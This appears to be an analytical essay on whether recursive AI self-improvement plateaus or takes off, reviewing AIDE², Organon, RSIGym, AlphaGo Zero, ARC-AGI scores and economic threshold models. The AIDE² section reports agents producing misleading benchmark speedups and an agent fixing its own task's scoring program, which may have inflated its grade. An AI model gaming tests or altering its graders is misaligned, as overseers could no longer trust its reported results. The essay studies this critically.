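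Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler fails this test because its second pass gained much less than its first within the same time limit. The faster copy was better at compiling and at making improvements, but there was less left for it to improve.

### Eight days without a reviewer

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether a research agent can improve its own efficiency. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on tasks such as training a model, solving combinatorial puzzles or improving another agent's scaffold. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. Each version gets the same amount of money for each task, so a higher score means it uses that money more efficiently.

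The verifier is a set of private tests. The inner agent sees public scores while it works, but the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it beats the current best version on the private tests, whose data the inner agent never sees. Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code from the program's own heuristics for a similar reason. He also reviewed its results about every 12 hours, whereas AIDE² ran for eight days on its own.

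The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, which built the system, had spent two years developing a research agent by hand, and that agent scored 0.749 on the same tests. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. This could happen even if the quality of the candidates never changed, because a record gets harder to beat the longer a search goes on. If you draw 100 random numbers, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and the hundredth a 1 in 100 chance. On average, there would be about 4.2 new records after the first number, and the three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3.

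The agreement is partly a coincidence. The first agent was deliberately simple, and some of the proposals were too faulty to grade. We can't tell from the number of accepted rewrites whether later ones built on earlier ones, or whether the system was running out of ideas.

The agents' gains carried over to other tasks. The researchers tested the original agent and the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that the run had not used, including one on weather forecasting. Both later versions beat the original on all four, and the version from step 85 matched or beat Weco's own agent. The grade used for selection kept rising after step 47, but the version from step 85 did better than the version from step 47 on only two of the benchmarks and worse on the other two.

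To deal with plateaus, the final agent took its best solution so far every five steps and continued from there with a different strategy. It also stopped including its whole history in every request to the model, which made requests about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The researchers can't tell which parts of its code matter, and one new rule for choosing solutions never changed a choice. If useless code keeps building up, later edits might become harder, as they did in AM.

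It also got better at respecting the purpose of a test. The researchers asked agents to write faster code for graphics chips, then checked whether the code was still faster in real training. The original agent produced misleading speedups in 55% of cases, and the final one in 32%. In the main run, one task's scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent fixed the program. The fix was useful, but it may account for part of the rise in the grade, because earlier versions could fail the whole task when one case failed.

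The paper calls this run recursive because each new version built on the last, but Weco's own agent did all the rewriting. In a separate "ignition test", the researchers made the version from step 47 the improver and compared it with Weco's agent in that role. Each ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 version and 0.782 for Weco's agent. The step-47 version got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

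The test also leaves out the most useful comparison, which would put the original simple agent in charge of the outer loop as well. That would show whether the system's gains had made it a better improver. A tie with an agent that people had spent two years developing could still mean a large improvement on the original. Even a clear win wouldn't meet Sunehag's standard, because both improvers started from the same code. Researchers would also have to compare the new gains with those from earlier rounds.

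More runs would be expensive, and the same agent can score well or badly by chance. If a lucky score gets a poor rewrite accepted, every later version builds on it.

### How systems get off a plateau

If a stalled system starts improving again after it changes its own method, it can't have stalled because the problem allowed no further improvement. *Organon* (2026) reports several such cases in a system that works on mathematical and programming problems. The system's main agent can revise the procedure that directs the worker agents that attempt the problems.

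In a circle-packing problem, the score rose by less than 0.0001 over 17 attempts, then improved after the main agent began giving its workers the best arrangement found so far. In a problem about autocorrelation (how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself), the record stood for 41 attempts, until the main agent gave workers the code of the strongest other solutions. Both cases resemble Haase's explanation of why AM leveled off, which was that the program couldn't use its own results as inputs. In these two problems, the results existed but the workers didn't have access to them.

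Other plateaus had different causes. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The record stood for 35 attempts, until the agent began basing each new attempt's computing time on how much the earlier solution had used. In a programming contest problem, the system spent too many attempts on one leading solution. After 20 attempts without progress, it spread its effort more widely and then found an improvement by combining solutions.

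This doesn't prove that the revisions ended the plateaus, because some of these records would probably have been beaten without them. If every attempt has the same chance of being the best, the best of the first 35 has a 50% chance of being beaten in the next 35. Researchers could test whether the revisions mattered by copying a stalled run and letting only one copy revise its procedure.

When an agent can change both its scaffold and its weights, more self-training may make it worse. *RSIGym* (2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and GPT agents on both kinds of change. Scaffold edits fixed recurring failures, so some of the improvement came from better use of abilities the model already had. In ten comparisons between a lightly trained model and a more heavily trained one, the more heavily trained model scored lower in eight and solved one more task in the other two. These were single tests on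 small sets of tasks, so they suggest a trend at most.

The Claude agents achieved the two best overall results. They spent longer looking for the causes of failures, and their sets of five runs took 24 to 37 hours in total. The GPT agents started training sooner and finished in 9 to 12 hours. An agent that stops searching early will stop improving, whether or not there was anything left to find.

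Other attempts stalled because the agent drew broad conclusions from too little evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier experiments and asked it to fix their scaffold. It made broad changes based on a single result and swapped rules without fixing the main faults. EURISKO also generalised from a few successes, but it tested its new rules and deleted the bad ones.

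In a Reddit post titled *What 1000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, a user called Megadragon9 reported that an agent could propose a useful one-time change. After a couple of weeks, Megadragon9 concluded that continuous improvement depends mainly on having a good system for running experiments and deciding which changes to build on. In 2026 this was often retold as a stronger claim, that someone had run more than 1,000 experiments with a self-improving agent, found one structural improvement and failed to build on it. The post is one person's account of a project and wasn't meant as a benchmark result, so it is weak evidence of a ceiling. But Megadragon9 agrees with the AIDE² researchers that unreliable tests can stop gains from building up.

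### Does a system need to understand itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offer a more general explanation for these plateaus. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. They propose a similar "introspection threshold" for self-improving AI, above which a system could simulate its own operation well enough to find its faults and choose changes that fix them.

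The paper describes a program that does this by getting a copy of its own code, running the copy for a limited number of steps, evaluating the result and using the evaluation to modify the code. The modified code is the next program in the series. Such a program can exist because a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain a complete description of itself. The conjecture is that, in the paper's formal model, only a system with this structure can sustain recursive self-modification. The structure doesn't guarantee that each new program will be better, since that depends on how well the previous program evaluates and modifies its code.

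According to the review, current language models have only parts of this ability. They have some sense of what they know, but they predict their own behaviour poorly, often miss their own errors and make only shallow changes to themselves. An agent that edits its scaffold can read all of the scaffold's code, but it can't read the weights of the model inside it, because they are far too large to fit into the text the model can process at once.

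EURISKO is evidence against the idea that lack of access to one's own code is the main obstacle. Its heuristics could reach all its code except a small part that Lenat protected, yet every attempt to rewrite its control loop produced bugs. EURISKO had more complete access to itself than today's agents have, but it understood much less of what it read. DGM-Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved even though they couldn't read their models' weights.

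The conjecture is consistent with this because it is about sustained improvement. But it has no definition of how many rounds count as sustained, so no experiment so far could refute it. The paper's evidence that models are bad at noticing their own errors is more useful. It shows that models are weak verifiers of their own work, a problem researchers can measure and reduce without deciding what it would take for a model to understand itself.

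### Old causes and new ones

Missing knowledge explains recent plateaus less well than the other old explanations do. Language models know far more than EURISKO did and still level off, sometimes within three rounds of self-training, although outside material can delay the plateau. Falling hit rates and a failure to reuse results still occur. But recent systems also stop because their verifier can't detect further improvements, because they can't change the model they run on, or because the researchers end the experiment. The evidence for these causes varies, and some of the runs in the table never reached a plateau.

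| System | What levelled off or ended | Old explanation that fits | New explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Test scores, after about three rounds | Falling hit rate: new questions repeat old ones. Well supported, because more variety prolonged the gains | Weak verifier: nothing outside the model checks the answers. Plausible |
| R-Few | Test scores, later than without human examples | Missing knowledge: the system relies on examples from people | None needed |
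| Models revising their own answers | Quality of the answers, after a few revisions | None | Weak verifier. Well supported, because outside feedback was missing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed improver | Benchmark scores, early in the run | No closure: better agents never become the improver. Well supported by the comparison with the full system | None needed |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | The run, after 80 rounds | None | Budget spent. The fixed base model also limits what a better scaffold is worth |
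| AIDE² | The run, after 99 proposed rewrites, with fewer accepted in the second half | Falling hit rate, though chance could explain the pattern | Budget spent, and noisy grades from the verifier |
| *Organon* on circle packing and autocorrelation | Best score, for 17 and 41 attempts | No closure: workers couldn't see earlier results. Plausible, but there was no control run | None needed |
| *Organon* on the Heilbronn problem | Best score, for 35 attempts | None | Budget: the system allocated computing time badly. Plausible, but there was no control run |
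| GPT agents in *RSIGym* | The search, after 9 to 12 hours for five runs | None | The agents stopped early, so the result doesn't show a ceiling |

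## Does the ceiling belong to the method or to the problem?

Some of the stalled systems started improving again when their method changed. A plateau counts against a takeoff only if the next method levels off at about the same place. We can sometimes tell before trying a new method that a ceiling belongs to the old one, because somebody else already does better. For example, untrained people can solve puzzles that defeat a program, so the program's ceiling can't be the limit of what is possible.

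### How Go programs passed professional players

In the early 2010s, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. They played like strong amateurs but couldn't beat a professional without a handicap. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo programs then beat the European champion and, within two years, were far stronger than any human player. The ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), except the first, which comes from a Google DeepMind chart (2017). They use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

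| Program | Known for | Elo rating | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Strong amateur play | about 1,900 | Tree search with random games |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | Tree search guided by neural networks that learned first from human games |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | Similar |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4,858 | AlphaGo Zero's algorithm plus human games and hand-made features |
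| AlphaGo Zero | Beating AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 5,185 | Self-play from random moves |

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). A tree search then uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities (π). The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner (z). Training adjusts the network's weights (θ) to reduce

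**(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²**

The first term is large when the network predicts the winner badly, and the second when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The third discourages very large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a 50% probability, but the search finds a strong reply and gives the move only 10%. Training pushes the network's probability towards 10%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find something subtler.

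The program is recursive in the weak sense, because each gain improves the games it learns from next. The rules of the game also give it a reliable verifier, and search continues to produce much stronger play than the network it trains. Even at the end of training, the network without search was rated only 3,055, below AlphaGo Fan.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. They warn that expert data may put a ceiling on what a system can learn. In this case the ceiling came from the data, since a program that learned without human games surpassed it.

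A second run used a network with twice as many layers and lasted 40 days. Its rating rose steeply in the first days and then more and more slowly, reaching 5,185. According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), that is more than 1,500 points above the best human players. If the Elo formula holds over so large a gap, a top professional would win about one game in 5,600 against the program. Human ability therefore did not determine where the program leveled off.

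### What each side made of AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his view. Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, which he attributed to people improving and simplifying the design. He concluded that progress that looked like a sudden takeoff didn't even require self-improvement.

Hanson answered that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. A general AI might still need a very large number of them, and we can't infer how many from one more example. Others pointed out that hardly anyone had been competing to build the best Go program. Where many firms already spend heavily, a newcomer is less likely to find an unused improvement that large.

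I think the result supports Yudkowsky about ceilings and Hanson about scope.

Human skill did not limit the programs in Go, and a method that stopped relying on human games went further than one that kept using them. But a World Economic Forum article (2017) notes that Go is a tightly constrained game in which both players see everything, and that the program needed accurate simulations of millions of games. Few practical problems can be simulated this way.

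The speed of AlphaGo Zero's learning also depends on that simulator. In its first run, it played 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a typical game lasts 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken more than twelve years, so the system must have been playing around 1,500 games at once. An AI that has to wait for a chemistry experiment or a long training run can't speed up its learning in the same way.

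### When a test runs out of questions

The ARC-AGI puzzles offer a similar test outside board games. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, designs them to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public without training. A low score on it must therefore reflect a limit of the method.

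OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize (2025) describes two new methods: reasoning systems, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering, and refinement loops, which arrived in 2025 and repeatedly revise a candidate solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically levels off as it gets more time to think. A better model can start above the level where a weaker one stopped improving.

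ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI score at launch was 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

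The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the second scaffold even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than on the standard scaffold with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had already found, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that similar changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The code around the models was therefore responsible for part of what looked like their own ceiling. The fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard scaffold is Astra's 62.7% on the same scaffold, although many reports used 99.9%.

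Test scores have to level off as they near 100%, even if the systems keep improving. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. Scores go from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, so the gains are 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25. On a graph this looks just like a self-improving program with a k of 0.5, but the models are improving at a constant rate and the gains shrink because fewer questions are left to get right. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier versions as effectively saturated.

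These results show that the low ceilings on the puzzles were temporary. They don't measure how far programs could improve beyond human ability, because people can solve every puzzle.

### Stacked S-curves

Progress with a single method often follows an S-curve, flattening as the method nears its limit. The overall record can keep rising if a new method takes over whenever an old one flattens. Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record in his 2026 blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" means S-curve). Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each reached a limit and gave way to the next. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft. A sequence of methods can therefore level off too.

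*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models progress as several S-curves multiplied together. If three methods each double a system's ability every year until they near their limits, ability rises eightfold a year while all three are growing. It rises fourfold a year after the first flattens, twofold after the second, and stops rising after the third. Growth from a fixed set of methods therefore slows in steps, and steady exponential growth requires new methods to keep arriving as old ones flatten.

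In a companion post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects that supply to continue. AI researchers developed modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, and models trained to reason at length in 2024. He thinks that if current methods stall, companies will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume within months.

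He estimates how soon a new method might arrive with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for processes we don't understand. If something has lasted for a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

**t / (a + t)**

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of an equally important advance within three years, and a 50% chance within nine. But the rule also supports the sceptics, because self-improving programs have been levelling off since AM in 1976, which gives only a 5/55, or 9%, chance that the pattern ends within five years. The answer depends on which record we use, as it did with Laplace's rule.

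### Who supplies the next method?

People supplied every new method in these examples. AlphaGo Zero learned to play through self-play, but self-play couldn't change the design of its network. Silver and colleagues measured how much that design mattered by training four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

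Progress on ARC-AGI took even more human effort. In the 2025 contest alone, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. OpenAI also acted from outside the model when it changed the scaffold settings, which tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

A sceptic can therefore accept that programs keep passing old ceilings and still deny that a program could do so on its own. Like the engineers in the earlier example, people who invent new methods can keep progress steady even if k is well below 1. This is a sound objection to treating the sequence as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

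It doesn't restore the argument from plateaus, though. That argument works only if improvements run out, and in Go and ARC-AGI there were plenty left for somebody to find. EURISKO and AlphaGo Zero lacked the ability to find a new method, which is a limit of those programs. We can't tell from past plateaus whether AI can acquire that ability.

### Fitting an S-curve too early

New methods would matter less if AI progress as a whole were already flattening. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that it may be, using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete. METR had found that this length was growing exponentially, but Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to its data on 15 leading models and estimated that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

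Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, so there is very little data on the slowdown. The S-curve fits the existing points much more closely than METR's exponential does, but Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to the raw task lengths, while METR fitted the logarithms. With raw lengths, the longest tasks have the most influence on the fit. Missing a 200-minute result by 10% adds 400 to the total squared error, while missing a 4-minute result by 50% adds only 4.

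Even a fair comparison would be hard to interpret because, as Newman warned, an S-curve looks like an exponential at first. In this made-up example, all three quantities start at 1 and initially double every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
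| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

In year 6, the three columns are within about 6% of each other. If the measurements can be off by 10%, nobody can tell which column is right. In year 12, the largest value is five times the smallest.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. On the standard S-curve, a quantity y with growth rate r and ceiling L grows at the rate

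**r × y × (1 − y/L)**

While y is small compared with L, the part in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the data. For some other S-curves, the ceiling has no effect until y reaches half of L, so even perfect measurements up to that point could not be used to estimate L. The data determine the ceiling only once growth has clearly slowed.

Sandberg and colleagues also found that premature fits usually put the inflection point close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, each later forecast put the turning point later, until the real one arrived. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it happens. The inflection point in June 2025 was estimated from data that end in November 2025, so it may be the same kind of error.

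*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released after the analysis was above the fitted curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data up to May 2026. They didn't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, so the shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of unit.

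None of this makes the exponential a safe forecast. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *All exponentials are eventually s-curves* argues that a growth model with no end is inadequate, and that holds for any physical process. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast. The title of their later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a much stronger claim.

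Ge and colleagues' more detailed model is harder to dismiss than their single S-curve. It multiplies one S-curve for basic language models by another for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so we can't use AI models released before then to tell which forecast is better. After that, its forecast levels off unless someone finds another advance as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field, not from curve-fitting.

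## Could a threshold be seen from below it?

We can learn little about a ceiling from a curve that is still rising. A run that has already stopped is more useful, because the height of its plateau measures k for that system. The total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − k, so

**k = 1 − first gain / total gain**

If a program gains 10 points in its first round and levels off 25 points above its starting score, k is 1 − 10/25, or 0.6. This is an average over the run, and it is too high if people helped the program along the way.

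A series of plateaus could therefore give warning of a threshold. In a made-up example, researchers run five generations of a self-improving system, each until it stops improving. Every generation gains one point in its first round, and k rises by 0.1 with each generation.

| Generation | k | Height of plateau | First gain divided by height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
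| 3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |

The heights rise slowly at first and then double between the fourth generation and the fifth. The last column falls in a straight line, so it gives an earlier warning. Extending the line after the third generation shows that it will reach zero at the sixth, where k is 1 and the gains stop dying out. Nuclear engineers use a similar plot to predict when a reactor will sustain a chain reaction.

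The plot works only if k rises steadily. If k stayed at 0.5 for five generations and then jumped to 1.5, the last column would stay at 0.5 and give no warning. If k rose to 0.8 and then fell again, the line would point to a threshold that doesn't exist. Both sides accept that EURISKO's k was below 1, at least by the end, but they disagree about how k changes as ability grows.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

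Burtsev models this change for a whole research system, including its people, computers and tests. He measures the system's ability, x, by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of research tasks. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means that the tasks cost about 1% less. Four other quantities determine whether gains compound, and how fast:

- a is how much a rise in x could increase the productivity of later research.
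- χ (chi) is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system.
- σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as x rises.
- τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement comes back as better research.

The speed of progress is then

**speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ**

Here r is the basic research effort, f(x) is how easy progress is at level x, and Φ (phi) is the help that research gets from AI, based on the ability AI had one delay earlier. Suppose a laboratory has a lucky break that raises x by a small extra amount. For each extra 1%, the remaining problems get σ% harder, which slows research. After the delay, AI's help makes research χa% more productive. If χa is larger than σ, research goes faster than it would have gone without the lucky break, and the laboratory's lead grows. Otherwise the lead shrinks. The ratio of the two effects is what Burtsev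 calls the recursive reproduction number:

**R = χa / σ**

In one of his scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5, and σ starts at 2. A 1% improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized, and the remaining problems are 2% harder. R is therefore 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the laboratory tested and adopted the AI's ideas more efficiently, raising χ to 0.75, R would be about 1.1 even though the AI was no more capable. The threshold therefore isn't at a fixed level of ability.

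R is similar to k in that extra gains compound when R is above 1. But R describes only what happens to gains beyond the progress people would make anyway, so a system with R below 1 can keep improving for decades.

The basic speed of research multiplies both effects equally, so it cancels out of R. A company that doubles its staff and computers may progress much faster without getting any closer to the threshold. This is why Burtsev says fast progress isn't evidence of self-amplification.

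His other main result is that amplification can begin before anyone sees it. Suppose x rises by 0.04 a year, σ is 2, the delay is six months and R has just reached 1.1. By his formula, an extra gain would take about 90 years to double. If research went ten times as fast, it would still take more than twelve years. However much effort goes into research, an improvement can't help until a successor incorporates it, so an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each delay. For the gain to double every month, R would have to be at least 64 with a six-month delay, or about 1.2 with a one-week delay.

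Burtsev illustrates this with five scenarios that differ only in a. He sets x to 0 today and 1 at the limit of current methods. He puts human-level AI at 0.5 and AI far beyond it at 0.8. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years, a figure he bases loosely on surveys of experts. The highest values of R in the table follow from his formulas.

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to AI far beyond it |
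|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Only the last transition takes months rather than years. With weak amplification, R rises above 1 when x is about 0.11 and falls below it again at about 0.3, well before human-level AI. An observer could live through this whole period and notice only good progress. Even with smooth scaling, where R never comes close to 1, feedback makes the second milestone arrive 22 years earlier.

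R always falls eventually in these scenarios, because research gets harder without bound as x approaches its upper limit of 1. A new method could raise that limit and start another period of amplification. A plateau after a takeoff would then look much like one before it, except for its height.

Watching one laboratory may also be misleading. Suppose that each unit of improvement at laboratory A leads to 0.7 more at A and 0.4 at laboratory B, and that each unit at B leads to 0.7 more at B and 0.4 at A. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification alone, but each unit leads to 1.1 more across the pair. In Burtsev's scenario of open competition, three such laboratories go from human-level AI to AI far beyond it in 2.8 years, although he assumes 20% less research effort than in his reference case.

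All these dates depend on values Burtsev chose to produce different kinds of behaviour. He says no direct estimates constrain the size of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The model shows which measurements would matter, but we can't use it to tell where AI research stands now.

### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI can help?

Economists have measured something close to Burtsev's σ in other fields. The best-known study, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, tends to fall as a field matures. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's estimate that the steady doubling of transistors on a chip now requires about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

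The 18-fold rise in the number of researchers, which sceptics often cite, doesn't settle whether feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of research. That rise is only about four doublings, whereas the number of transistors on the best circuits doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022. The periods don't match exactly, but each doubling of research effort seems to have come with around six doublings of transistors. Chips couldn't do the work of chip researchers, but if they could have, that return might have been enough for runaway growth.

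Genewein and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that AI could close the gap. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. But this compares about a year of growth in computing power with four decades of rising difficulty. If the new researchers quickly got through the next four decades' worth of problems, they would soon need another 18-fold increase. Genewein and his co-authors also note that extra researchers would still need to run experiments.

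Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, independently derived a threshold similar to Burtsev's and tried to quantify it. They describe the loop with three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model to a given standard takes less computing power. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Gains compound if the product of the three elasticities is above 1.

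Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research effort by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI compares models that took different tests. A 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points on this index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it 1% more productive, which brings another 1% gain in efficiency. The threshold is therefore 15% per point. They estimate the figure at around 9%, which gives a k of about 0.6.

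The position of the threshold is very uncertain, though. It depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and the paper lists several estimates of this. Some cover only pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, and others the whole development process. The last two columns of the table come from the paper's formula, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research effort | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
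|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | about 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1 | about 15% |
| 3.5 times | Whole process | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 10 times | Whole process | 2.1 | about 7% |

The highest threshold in the table is nearly six times the lowest. An actual gain of 9% per point would be far below the threshold in the first row but above the one in the last. How close the threshold appears therefore depends on which estimate one believes.

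The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, but found almost no public data on how much the companies spend running AI for their own research.

They also cite studies of past software progress, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published by the research group Forethought. These studies estimate that discovering better algorithms doesn't make the next ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate on its own. Any acceleration would have to come from another feedback loop, such as AI doing research.

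### Limits on computing power

A shortage of computers could keep k below 1 even if AI became an excellent researcher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, ten times as many AI researchers with the same computers could choose better experiments but couldn't run more of them. How much that would help is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

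Computing limits also make k harder to estimate from a graph of progress. A shortage of computing power is hard to notice while companies are buying several times as many chips every year. If purchases slowed, the same AI researchers might add much less to progress, and k would fall without any change in their ability.

Gains can compound for a while and then run out. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can make only the second cheaper. Each time AI halves the cost of that step, the total falls, from $100 million to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then about $56 million. The total always stays above $50 million, so efficiency never doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think AI's uneven abilities make them likely. During a spurt, k could pass 1 and then fall back, as R does in Burtsev's scenarios.

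A spurt could also go unnoticed outside the laboratory. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms, such as optimising code. If the data needed for other kinds of work were scarce, these abilities could improve quickly while the wider economy hardly changed.

### Mediocre before excellent

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument that people would see a takeoff coming. He set it out in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, and defended it in a debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, quotes both men at length.

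Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. AI should speed up research a little, then a lot, before it speeds it up enormously. In terms of k, there should be systems at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 before there is one at 1.5. Developers have a strong incentive to build these intermediate systems, because each would be valuable. If an easy change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably make that change soon.

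He turns this into a prediction about the world economy, which was then doubling about every 25 years. He expects output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, but he gives a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that gradual changes in k don't produce gradual changes in results, and pointed to the difference between a multiplier of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The arithmetic is right, but the difference becomes large only after many rounds. This table gives the total gain when the first round adds one point.

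| Rounds completed | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
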